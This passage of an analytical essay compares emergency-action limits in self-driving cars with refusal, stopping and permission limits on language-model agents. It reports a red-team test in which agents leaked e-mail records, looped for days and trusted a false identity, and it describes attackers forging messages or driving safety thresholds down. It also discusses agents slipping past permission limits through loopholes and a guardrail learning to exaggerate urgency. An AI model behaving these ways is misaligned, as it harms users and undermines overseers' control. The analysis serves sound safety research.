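The record also depends on what companies disclose. After the San Francisco collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise says one reason the department gave was that the company, in a meeting the morning after the collision, had not disclosed that its car had pulled forward and dragged the pedestrian. Without this detail, the event would look like a collision caused by another driver, and nobody would have reason to examine the fallback.

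Manufacturers could collect better data, since Volkswagen's figures on the off switch show that a manufacturer can count events across millions of trips. While drafting FMVSS 127, NHTSA considered but did not adopt a requirement that cars store data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. The NTSB supported data storage because it is otherwise very hard to establish whether these systems were active in a crash. Volkswagen objected that judging whether an activation was justified usually requires camera images, which most current cars cannot store.

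Such a recorder would have improved the figures on false braking, but it would have missed most withheld actions, because it starts when a car brakes hard and a limit on emergency braking prevents that. The Uber car in Tempe lost less than 10 km/h before the impact. If Herzberg had walked slightly faster and the car had narrowly missed her, the recorder would have stored nothing. To count such cases, the software would have to log every time a limit weakened, delayed or blocked a command.

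## Software agents: refusal, stopping and permission limits

An agent built on a language model acts by generating text that other software carries out. It can run commands, send e-mails, edit files or buy things. The model's developer trains it to refuse some requests. The company that deploys the agent decides which tools it may use, which steps need a person's approval and when to shut it down. Like a cap on braking, these limits can exclude the one action that would have prevented a disaster.

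There are good reasons to constrain agents. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, cite a two-week test in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make agents fail in a live laboratory environment and documented eleven failures. Some agents entered loops that used up resources for nine days. Others disclosed 124 e-mail records in response to unauthorised requests, or believed a false identity, which led to the whole system being compromised. A time limit, an approval step and an identity check would have addressed these three failures with little downside, because none of the harmful actions was also a way out of an emergency.

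### When doing nothing is safe

When one of these limits blocks an action, the usual fallback is to do nothing. This is nearly always safe for a chatbot. If it refuses to give instructions for building a bomb, the world stays as it was. But an agent in the middle of a task may have started something that will get worse if the agent stops, or may face a danger it did not cause.

In the notation of the first section, let 0 stand for doing nothing. Refusing to act for one step in state *x* is safe exactly when *f*(*x*, 0) is still recoverable. Stopping for good requires more, because the system must then stay out of the failure set without further action from the agent.

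As an invented example, a shopping agent must bring a cart below $50 before checkout. It has two steps left and can remove one item in each. The cart contains items costing $40, $35, $20 and $10, or $105 in total. If the agent chooses as well as possible in the second step, its first step leads to these results:

| First step | Total at checkout | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the $40 item | $30 | $20 under |
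| Remove the $35 item | $30 | $20 under |
| Remove the $20 item | $45 | $5 under |
| Remove the $10 item | $55 | $5 over |
| Do nothing | $65 | $15 over |

A single refusal makes failure inevitable here, and so does an approval step that takes as long as one removal, like the one-second wait in Tempe. Removing the $10 item also makes failure inevitable, even though it lowers the total.

### A guardrail with a way out

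A *guardrail* is software that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that most guardrails judge the text instead of its consequences, and that blocking an action does not help an agent that is already in danger. Their guardrail works as a safety filter, replacing a dangerous action with a better one.

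The failure set describes outcomes in the world, such as a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. A function ℓ(*s*) measures how far the true state *s* is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The agent never sees *s* directly and has only an internal representation *z*, which encodes its recent observations and actions. The safe set therefore contains representations, namely every *z* from which some way of acting keeps the corresponding true state out of the failure set forever.

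This is a viability kernel for the world as the agent represents it. If a shop's page doesn't show the delivery charge, two carts with different final prices can look identical to the agent. Under a strict definition, such a representation would be safe only if every real state it could stand for is safe. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this, but for simplicity they assume each representation corresponds to a single state.

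The *safety value function* gives the closest the agent will come to failure if it acts as well as possible:

V(*z*) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(*s*ₜ)).

A representation belongs to the safe set exactly when V(*z*) is at least zero. The guardrail evaluates a single action *a* with a second function, Q(*z*, *a*), which gives the closest approach to failure if the agent takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the shopping example, where only the total at checkout counts, the Q values are 20, 20, 5, −5 and −15 (last column of the table).

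A computer doesn't have to examine every possible future to find these values, because they satisfy a recursion:

Q(*z*, *a*) = min(ℓ(*s*′), V(*z*′)), with V(*z*) = max over *a* of Q(*z*, *a*),

where *s*′ and *z*′ are the next state and representation. If the next state is uncertain, the recursion uses the average of V(*z*′). This is a weakness when failures are rare but severe. An action with a 90% chance of a margin of 10 and a 10% chance of −50 has an average of 4, so it counts as safe.

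The three parts of the filter follow from Q. The monitor computes Q for the action that the agent proposes. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q. If the Q values were exact, the filter would intervene only when the proposed action would make failure inevitable.

The values are not exact, because a neural network has to learn them from simulated trials. To make the learning converge, Pandya and colleagues use a discounted recursion, in which distant failures count for less:

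Q(*z*, *a*) = (1 − γ)ℓ(*s*′) + γ min(ℓ(*s*′), V(*z*′)).

Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure and is −1 from then on. The discounted value *k* steps before the failure is 1 − 2γ^(*k* − 1). With γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the failure is at least 70 steps away, so the monitor would approve a state from which failure is unavoidable. A γ closer to 1 lets the monitor detect more distant failures but makes learning harder.

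The guardrail is a small version of the Llama language model, with about a billion parameters. When it generates text, it adds the learned safety values to its ordinary scores for each possible next word fragment. This keeps the output readable while steering it towards safe actions.

### Driving from a written description

In the first test, a language model drove a simulated car past obstacles. At each step it received a written description of the car's position and heading, the obstacles and the road's edges, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. A trip succeeded if the car reached its goal without hitting anything or leaving the road.

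Pandya and colleagues compared their guardrail with a "privileged" version that could read the true state directly, and with general-purpose models prompted to act as safety filters without extra training. They also trained two "myopic" policies on verdicts about individual actions. The verdicts came from the privileged version for one policy and from a language model for the other.

| System in control | Reached goal | Failed |
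|---|---|---|
| Privileged guardrail | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, privileged verdicts | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| New guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The two myopic policies show that the difficulty lies in judging individual actions. A policy can learn to recover almost as well as the privileged guardrail if it gets reliable verdicts on each action, but the language models could not reliably identify which actions would still leave a way out. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 had hardly any opportunity to reason, so a current model might do much better.

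The new guardrail's main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. The researchers compared its monitor's verdicts with what happened when the proposed action went ahead and the guardrail's own fallback policy then took over. The monitor had approved the action in 99% of the cases where the fallback policy succeeded, but also in 44% of the cases where it failed. Like an outer approximation of the kernel, the guardrail can therefore intervene too late, after allowing an action from which it cannot recover.

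### The timing of the handover

Next, the guardrail supervised other models and took over only when its monitor detected danger. Pandya and colleagues compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail that detects unsafe output but has no recovery policy. They retrained LlamaGuard for this task on examples labelled by whether the next state was a failure.

LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, so a car about to crash counted as not having crashed. The share of trips that reached the goal was no higher with LlamaGuard than without a guardrail. The new guardrail produced the highest share for every model tested.

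Giving LlamaGuard a recovery policy brought no substantial improvement, because LlamaGuard handed over control too late. This was true even of the myopic policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of trips when it drove the whole way. On the track from the first section, a monitor that checks only the next move would accept a car at speed 4 with 4 free cells. The car needs 6 cells to stop even with its strongest brakes, so no emergency manoeuvre could stop it in time.

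However, the test somewhat understates the value of stopping, because the simulated car can only steer, not brake. A real car that slows down when its guardrail detects danger will often avoid the collision or make it less severe. The result applies best to processes that continue whatever the agent does, such as an aircraft's flight or a payment scheduled for midnight.

### A shopping budget and a back-seat adviser

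In the second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama removed items but left more expensive ones in the cart. The new guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The guardrail's base model, without the guardrail training, succeeded with five. A difference of two carts could easily be chance, and GPT-4o's result suggests that some recovery problems need no special guardrail.

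The third test returned to the simulated road, but now the guardrail could only give advice to the driver, which was another language model. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it seemed urgent. The guardrail received the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so the test measured how well it could persuade. These were the failure rates:

| Advice | Driver | Comparison | New guardrail |
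|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | Ordinary | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| At every step | Heeds only urgent advice | 56.7% | 46.5% |
| Only when the monitor detects danger | Ordinary | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Only when the monitor detects danger | Heeds only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% |

The comparison is with advice from the untrained model in the first two rows and with a driver who received no advice in the last two.

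Even when the guardrail had the correct manoeuvre to recommend, it failed about half the time with the stubborn driver. An emergency action that depends on someone else's cooperation is only partly available. The guardrail adapted by stressing the danger and putting its recommendation in capitals. Such emphasis is useful in a real emergency, but training that rewards only the outcome also rewards exaggeration, and people stop listening after too many false alarms.

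### How far the results transfer

The guardrail transferred well between agents. Pandya and colleagues trained it once and used it to supervise larger models without retraining it or accessing the models' internals. This is useful for a company that changes models every few months.

The three tests do not measure whether the guardrail works in other surroundings, because it was trained and tested on the same kind of simulated road. Training it requires a simulator that reliably detects whether each trial ended in failure. Few office tasks have one, and a company cannot let an agent make thousands of mistaken payments from its real accounts as training. The guardrail also uses a single definition of failure, and Pandya and colleagues leave changing definitions to future work.

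The failure rates are also far too high for unsupervised use. In the driving test, nearly one trip in five failed, compared with about one in eight for the privileged version. The experiments give good reason to have a recovery policy and to train it together with the monitor that triggers it, but they don't show that such a guardrail would make a real agent safe.

### A controller that can only tighten

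Marín and Chaudhary start from the same mathematics but reach almost the opposite design. They worry about agents that stay within their permissions but gradually become unsafe. Their software, RiskGate, monitors agents for changes in behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups of people and suspicious sequences of actions. In their example, an agent attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, and RiskGate blocks the fifth. Each transfer is below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve, but together they would come to $24,000.

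A component called Autopilot adjusts the thresholds at which RiskGate intervenes. If *u* is the list of current thresholds, with lower values being stricter, the Autopilot may choose from

{ *u*′ : *u*′ ≤ *u* } ∪ { STOP }.

It can keep the thresholds, lower them or shut the agent down. It can never raise them.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted action and that the system can stay viable forever. In their proof, STOP is always permitted and a stopped system counts as viable, so the Autopilot can choose STOP whenever the agent is about to leave the acceptable region.

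The same definition would make every state on the track recoverable, because the car's computer could always switch itself off. If it did so one cell from the wall, the car would count as safe even as it rolled on and crashed. The theorem guarantees only that the controller never runs out of moves. Marín and Chaudhary call it "deliberately weak" and note that they do not model what happens after STOP, when people have to take over.

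The paper hypothesises that the system can stay within bounds without stopping, which would be useful if true. This would require tightening to work faster than the agent's behaviour drifts, which has not yet been tested in practice. Even then, the acceptable region is defined by statistics about the agent's behaviour, so an agent could behave exactly as usual while failing to stop a payment that empties the account.

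They have also not measured how often RiskGate detects real problems or raises false alarms. Their two worked examples apply the equations to assumed numbers. In one, a system that screens 500 loan applications blocks more and more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, a forecast based on the overall safety index predicts another 1,219 before the index reaches zero, but the system will reach the limit on unequal treatment after only 181 more. Marín and Chaudhary call this forecast conservative, but it overestimates the remaining time, which is the dangerous kind of error. In the example, a separate target for unequal treatment triggers the intervention in time.

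### Why it may never loosen

The controller can only tighten limits because an attacker could otherwise trick it into relaxing them. RiskGate calculates its margin as (τ − *D*)/τ, where *D* is how far the agent's behaviour has drifted and τ is the threshold. With a drift of 0.080 and a threshold of 0.085, the margin is 6%. If an attacker gets the threshold doubled, the margin rises to 53% and the system looks healthy, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

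Marín and Chaudhary extend this argument to *break-glass* mechanisms, which let staff override a restriction in an emergency. Someone who steals the credentials can loosen the defences, which will still appear to be on. This is a serious objection to any emergency access that relies on a password alone.

But a controller that can only tighten its thresholds is open to a different attack. Someone who can make the agent's behaviour look abnormal can drive the thresholds down until the agent cannot do its job, and then force it to stop. If the agent controls a hospital's supply orders or a power grid, stopping it may be the attacker's goal.

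False alarms can have the same effect without an attacker. RiskGate's default settings allow a healthy agent to trigger a drift alarm in up to 1% of checks. When a threshold is crossed, the Autopilot lowers it, which makes the next false alarm more likely. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the Autopilot cannot undo excessive restrictions and that a person must do so. Another component, which learns which thresholds work best, offers a slower remedy. Until the restrictions are loosened, the agent has fewer ways to respond to a real emergency.

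### Emergency provisions in written rules

Companies also limit their models through written rules. If the rules are all prohibitions, a model can obey them all at once by refusing, but refusal may break a rule if the list also includes a duty to act.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, are "mostly prohibitive", according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. But an earlier version, from February 2025, also contained a rule that sounds like a duty to act, which Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists under the heading "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

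OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new Spec also has a section on human oversight, under which models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Together, these demands suggest that an agent ordered to shut down halfway through an urgent repair should warn that stopping now is dangerous, and then stop. Whoever gave the order is then responsible for any emergency action, so it matters that the warning reaches them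 and that they have time to read it.

For chatbots, the emergency action is often giving information. Suppose a business restricts its assistant to questions about recipes, and a user writes that a guest is having a severe allergic reaction. Refusing to discuss medicine obeys the restriction but withholds the advice to call an ambulance. An emergency exception that the business cannot switch off would solve this, in the same way as lifting a braking limit at the edge of the kernel. A false alarm would also do less harm here, because it adds one unnecessary sentence to a reply, while unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

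According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources to users in distress and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases.

Anthropic limits when its Claude models can stop. Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user as a last resort, but Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that it will not do so if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. This restriction applies where stopping could do the most harm, whereas stopping is the one action that RiskGate always permits.

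A model learns written rules in training and may not follow them, so they are less dependable than a limit in a car's software. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, says that Claude might not always live up to it and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI also says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by KIberblick.

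Other limits operate outside the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) mentions real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs, and a company can deny an agent access to a tool. A model that has learned to help in emergencies cannot lift such a block. As with cars, limits that are harmless separately can be fatal in combination, so checking whether an emergency action is available requires testing the model together with everything around it.

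### Penalties for having an effect

A designer cannot list every side effect that an agent should avoid. An *impact penalty* is meant to cover the unlisted ones by subtracting points whenever the agent changes its surroundings, compared with some baseline. If the baseline is the obvious one, what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, then preventing a disaster counts as a large impact, because the disaster would have happened without the agent.

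Suppose an agent looks after a company's computers and loses 0.01 points for every file whose fate differs from the baseline. A failing disk is about to destroy 1,000 files, which the agent could copy elsewhere. On another day, an employee is about to delete 1,000 old files, which the agent could prevent. The penalties under three designs are:

| Design | Rescue files | Let disk fail | Block the deletion | Allow the deletion |
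|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference from doing nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Any difference from the starting state | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only losses compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each copy counts as the original file. The first design discourages the rescue. The second encourages it, but also encourages the agent to stop employees from deleting their own files. The third is neutral, so the agent rescues the files only if something else in its instructions gives it a reason to.

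If the designer remembers to reward the agent for saving files, the reward can outweigh the penalty. In the first design, any reward above 0.01 points per file is enough. But the penalty is meant to cover things that designers forget, and for those there is no reward to outweigh it. The third design avoids this problem, though it gives no help in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

### Where the comparison with vehicles weakens

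A car's stopping distance follows from physics, but no comparable law describes how a customer will respond to an e-mail or what a program will do after someone changes one of its settings. A software agent may therefore be unable to tell that it is in an emergency, and an investigator may be unable to establish afterwards whether a forbidden action would have helped.

The failure set is often unclear too. The distance to failure can be measured exactly for a $50 budget, but not for a company's reputation. It can even be unclear whether a change tightens or relaxes a limit. In the loan example, the Autopilot responds by penalising wrongful blocks more heavily, which should reduce the number of applicants blocked. Marín and Chaudhary count this as a tightening because it restricts the system that sets the thresholds, but for the applicants it is a relaxation.

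A software agent also has far more possible actions than a car. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^100 possible commands of 20 fragments, so nobody can check them all. As a result, a permission limit can remove less than its designer intended. A cap on braking removes hard braking, but an agent that may not delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with blanks. The same loophole may let an agent take an emergency action that its designer had forbidden, and to an outside observer this looks the same as evading a safety rule.

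Unlike a car crash, some software failures can be undone. For example, a company with a recent backup can restore a deleted file. Being able to undo an action takes some states out of the failure set and makes drastic steps less risky. This doesn't help once the recipient has withdrawn a payment or someone has read a confidential e-mail.

The most important difference is that an attacker can choose some of a software agent's actions by deceiving it with a forged message. The theorem that extra actions never shrink the viability kernel assumes that whoever chooses the actions is trying to avoid failure. With an attacker, a state is safe only if the agent can still recover after any action the attacker could trigger, so adding an action can make the safe set smaller. For example, permission to move all of a company's money to another bank could save the money when the company's own bank is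 about to fail, but it also lets an attacker empty the account with a convincing forged warning.

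## Designs that keep emergency actions available

Lifting a limit only at the edge of the full kernel preserves every recoverable state, but for most machines nobody can compute that edge. Engineers have therefore developed designs that approximate this with less information. A car can loosen its comfort limits when it finds no acceptable plan, or always keep a pre-checked escape plan. It can also respond more strongly as a gap closes, or start responding earlier.

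### Relaxing limits in order of priority

In *model predictive control*, a car plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each plan must satisfy a list of constraints. If another driver does something unexpected, there may be no plan that satisfies them all.

Prignoli, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications*, rank the constraints so that the car gives up comfort before safety. The designer defines several modes, each with its own list of limits that the car may exceed:

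| Mode | What the car may relax |
|---|---|
| 1 | Following distance |
| 2 | Following distance and the limit on braking |
| 3 | Limits on sideways acceleration and jerk, to change lanes |

As long as other vehicles come no closer than predicted, the car keeps to all its limits. When one comes closer, the controller uses the first mode on the list that makes a plan possible. It relaxes the limits as little as it can, and never beyond what the vehicle can physically do. If the comfort limit on braking is 3 m/s² and avoiding a collision takes 4 m/s², the car brakes at about 4 m/s², even if its brakes could deliver 9. Finding the smallest relaxation takes too long to compute while driving, so the researchers trained two neural networks for each mode, one to predict whether the mode will work and the other to predict how far to relax the limits.

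The controller was tested in two simulated emergencies based on recorded motorway traffic, and the car avoided a collision in both. In the first, a vehicle cuts across the car's path from the left. Giving up the following distance is not enough, so the car switches to mode 2 and brakes beyond its comfort limit. Once the danger passes, it returns to mode 1 and gently restores the gap. In the second, a vehicle cuts in so abruptly that the car might not be able to brake hard enough to stop behind it, so the car switches to mode 3 and moves into the left lane.

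Two successful scenarios show that the method can work, but not how often it fails. The safety proof assumes that the other vehicle deviates from its expected behaviour by no more than a certain amount and that the networks' errors are small. If the deviation is too large, the algorithm reports a failure and exits. A designer should add a last mode for this case in which the car brakes as hard as it can, which would still make the collision less severe. A network error could also make the car swerve when it only needed to slow down, if the network wrongly rejects the two braking modes.

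The usual alternative to ranking constraints is to assign a penalty for breaking each one. Prignoli and colleagues point out that choosing the penalties becomes impractical as the number of constraints grows. A ranking is also easier to inspect, because an engineer can see from it which constraint the car will break first.

### An escape plan that the car has already checked

A self-driving car can keep a safe way out available by planning its escape before an emergency occurs. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff describe software that checks every plan before the car follows it. The software predicts everything other road users could legally do in the next few seconds. It then finds the last moment on the planned path at which the car could still escape, and adds an escape plan that starts there and ends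 in a safe state, such as a standstill.

The car may follow only plans that have passed this check. If the software finds no escape for a new plan, the car continues with the previous plan, including its escape. The car starts from a standstill, which is safe, so by induction it always has a checked escape.

Comfort is a soft constraint in these escape plans. The planner penalises braking more heavily as it gets harder, but can still brake hard, up to a fixed maximum. In the experiments, that maximum was only 4 m/s², with a jerk limit of 10 m/s³. From its target speed of 50 km/h, the test car would need 27 metres to stop under these limits, or 17 metres if it could brake at 8 m/s². The planner will therefore find no escape by braking in some states where harder braking would have worked.

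Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. For some, they replaced the normal planner with a malicious one that set random speeds and steered from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy, and the escape plan stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In other experiments, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that had cut in and around a foam pedestrian. Its sideways acceleration never exceeded 4.8 m/s².

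To find out how often the software would intervene in normal traffic, they drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times and checked the human driver's inputs afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have triggered an escape plan:

| Reason | Checks |
|---|---|
| Driver following too closely | 26 |
| Uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 |
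| Software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 |
| Software failed to compute an escape | 14 |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 |

The researchers judged the first three reasons justified and the last three unjustified, so more than half of the triggers were false alarms. Several triggers can come from one event, as all seven in the last row did. The causes of the false alarms are specific enough to fix. The car returns to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes.

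The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff argue that passengers would not immediately notice, but this seems doubtful. At the route's average speed, the car would be braking at about 2.1 m/s², roughly the level that participants in the Delft comfort study would have called terrible.

The guarantee holds only if others act legally. The prediction adapts when somebody breaks a rule, but by then the existing escape plan may no longer work.

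### How the choice of backup causes unnecessary manoeuvres

Other safety filters use a *backup policy*, which is a standard manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. *Backup control barrier functions* keep the agent in states from which the backup would succeed if it began immediately. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that this suits machines with limited actions, because the backup policy already supplies a permitted action. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) notes, however, that the method protects only part of the original safe set.

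The size of that part depends on the backup policy, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes. On the track from the first section, a backup that cuts the speed by 2 each step covers all 31 recoverable states, while one that cuts it by 1 covers only 24. A designer should therefore let the backup use the machine's full strength.

A badly chosen backup can also cause erratic behaviour. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares backup CBFs with two other filters. *Model predictive shielding* allows the normal action if the backup would still work one step later. *Gatekeeper* also checks further ahead, and allows the normal action if the agent can safely continue as planned for some time and then switch to the backup.

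In one simulation, a robot has to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it, faster than the robot can move. The backup is to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car drives along a clear motorway lane, and the backup is to move to an empty lane further over. The lane between them contains another vehicle. The percentages show how much of the time each filter left the normal policy in control, averaged over five trials:

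| Filter | Hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

On the motorway, the first two filters made the car change lanes even though it could have continued in its own clear lane, because they tested whether the lane change would remain possible. In the hallway, they kept sending the robot back to the pocket.

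Looking further ahead removes these false alarms but relies more on predictions. In the hallway, gatekeeper searched up to 10 seconds ahead, and an obstacle that unexpectedly sped up could have invalidated its plan. Kim and colleagues warn that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if the search is too short.

### Combining several backups

An agent with several backup policies is safe if at least one of them would work. Together, the backups can cover far more states than any single one. But a filter that enforces the conditions for every backup at once confines the agent to states where all of them work, and a filter for a single backup confines it to the states that backup covers.

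Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, solve this with one extra variable. Let *h*ⱼ be the barrier function for backup *j*, and let *h* be the largest of these functions in the current state. In its simplest form, the filter requires

ḣⱼ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*ⱼ(*x*)) − ωρ(*h*ⱼ(*x*) − *h*(*x*))

for every *j*. The function ρ is zero when its argument is zero and positive otherwise, and the filter can make ω as large as it needs to. The backup with the largest margin therefore has to meet the ordinary barrier condition, while the filter can relax the conditions for the others. As the agent moves, a different backup can take over without an abrupt switch.

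The proof assumes that wherever several backups would work, a single action satisfies the ordinary condition for all of them. This is more than safety requires, since one working backup is enough. The assumption may also fail for a car that can either brake or swerve, because both use the same tyre grip. Ong and colleagues note that the proof still works if only the backups tied for the largest margin share such an action.

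The researchers tested the method on two simulated spacecraft with weak actuators. One had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction while following a path along the edge of the permitted region. It did this with five backups but not with one. The other had to avoid a debris field while orbiting the asteroid Bennu, and could accelerate at most 0.00025 m/s² in each direction. It followed its intended orbit much more closely with four backups than with one. Neither test included a sudden, unexpected event. The method also checks each backup's path only at sample points, which the researchers assume is enough.

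### Barriers for a car that is already too close

When a vehicle cuts in close ahead, the car may suddenly be outside its safe set. An ordinary barrier condition then requires only that the shortfall in the gap shrink gradually. *Graceful Vehicle Collision Avoidance using a Second-Order Nonlinear Barrier Constraint* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2025) shows that a car can meet this condition throughout and still crash. In the paper's simulation, a car is travelling at 30 m/s when a vehicle doing 10 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead. The required gap is 62 metres, and the cars collide even though the shortfall shrinks as intended.

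Their *graceful* barrier measures the actual gap *D* as a share of the required gap:

*h* = *D*/(*D*₀ + *Tv*),

where *D*₀ is 2 metres and *T* is 2 seconds. The value is 1 when the car has exactly the gap it needs and 0 when it hits the other vehicle. The car must satisfy

ḣ ≥ α(1/*h* − 1).

The car may use up some of its spare distance when *h* is above 1, but has to restore the gap when *h* is below 1. The required rate of recovery grows without limit as *h* approaches zero. With α = 0.5 per second, *h* must rise by 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, and by 4.5 per second when it is 0.1.

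With this rule, the simulated car avoided a collision from starting gaps of 10, 30 and 70 metres. But its brakes had no limit. Putting the starting values into the equations gives the deceleration that each rule demands at the first instant. The second column gives the constant deceleration that would just avoid a collision:

| Starting gap | Just enough | Ordinary barrier | Graceful barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
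| 10 m | 20 m/s² | 23 m/s² | 562 m/s² |
| 30 m | 6.7 m/s² | 18 m/s² | 55 m/s² |

At 10 metres, the ordinary barrier initially requires enough braking to avoid a collision, but it requires less as the car slows. A real car could not avoid a collision from that distance under any barrier, because its tyres can deliver only about 9 m/s² of deceleration. From 30 metres, both rules would begin with full braking. With these settings, a car with 9 m/s² brakes would behave almost identically under the two rules. Even when a collision is only just avoidable, the ordinary barrier requires full braking until the closing speed has fallen to about 4 m/s, and any remaining collision would be at walking pace.

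A second version of the rule controls jerk and includes a limit on braking. When the barrier and the brake limit conflict, the program may violate the barrier condition and take a penalty. The researchers simulated a vehicle cutting in 15 metres ahead at 17 m/s while the car was travelling at 26.8 m/s. The car braked at its limit, avoided a collision and later restored the required gap, whether the other vehicle then sped up or slowed down. Constant braking of about 3.2 m/s² would also have avoided a collision, so these were not extreme tests.

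Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, prove that this kind of barrier prevents a catastrophe after the agent has left its preferred safe set. Their examples again ignore the limits of the machine. In one, an object one metre from a wall is moving towards it at 25 m/s, and must decelerate by at least 313 m/s² to stop in time. The barrier cannot save a real machine that is outside its full kernel. In practice, it is useful because it makes an agent that is much too close brake as hard as it can, instead of easing off while its safety measurements improve.

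### Acting earlier

A car can brake more gently if it starts before another vehicle has finished cutting in. In *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car a program that predicts lane changes from features such as other vehicles' sideways movement and the gaps around them. When the program predicts that a vehicle will change lanes, the car treats that vehicle as if it were already in the new lane.

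In the test, a vehicle stuck behind a slower one moves into the car's lane. Without prediction, the car began to brake 0.97 seconds before the collision. With prediction, it responded about 2.5 seconds earlier and avoided the collision, either by braking or by changing lanes. The table covers the three seconds before the collision, and the same period for the cars that avoided it:

| Response | Peak deceleration | Peak forward or backward jerk |
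|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 6.4 m/s² | 11.9 m/s³ |
| Early braking | 4.4 m/s² | 4.1 m/s³ |
| Early lane change | 0.6 m/s² | 1.1 m/s³ |

Early braking was safer but not comfortable. On a standard measure of vibration, it scored 1.42 m/s², compared with 1.52 for late braking. Both values fall between "uncomfortable" and "very uncomfortable". Changing lanes was much smoother, but the researchers tested it on a road with an extra free lane.

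Each row comes from one run, chosen as representative of three. The study also doesn't report how often the program predicts a lane change that never happens. This matters because a car that brakes for every vehicle drifting towards its lane would also drive erratically, although more gently. Prediction also doesn't help with dangers that appear without warning.

### When to act

All these designs can react to a danger that does not exist. The consequences differ:

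| Design | Main evidence | Effect of a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-driven limits | Two simulated emergencies | Braking or swerving beyond comfort limits |
| Checked escape plan | 127 experiments with a real car, recorded traffic | Escape plan runs until a new plan passes |
| Several backups | Two simulated spacecraft | The filter steers away from an imaginary obstacle |
| Graceful barrier | Simulated cut-ins | Braking that becomes stronger as the imaginary gap closes |
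| Lane-change prediction | One simulated situation | Early braking or an unnecessary lane change |

To decide when to act, a designer has to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed emergency. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, given what the sensors report. Let *H* be the harm that the action averts if it is real, and *C* the harm that the action causes if it is not. Acting is better than doing nothing when

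*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose braking hard for a real pedestrian averts 100 units of harm, and braking hard for no reason causes 1 unit on average. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The car should brake if the probability of a real pedestrian is above about 1%. If a lorry is following closely and unnecessary braking would cause 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 9%.

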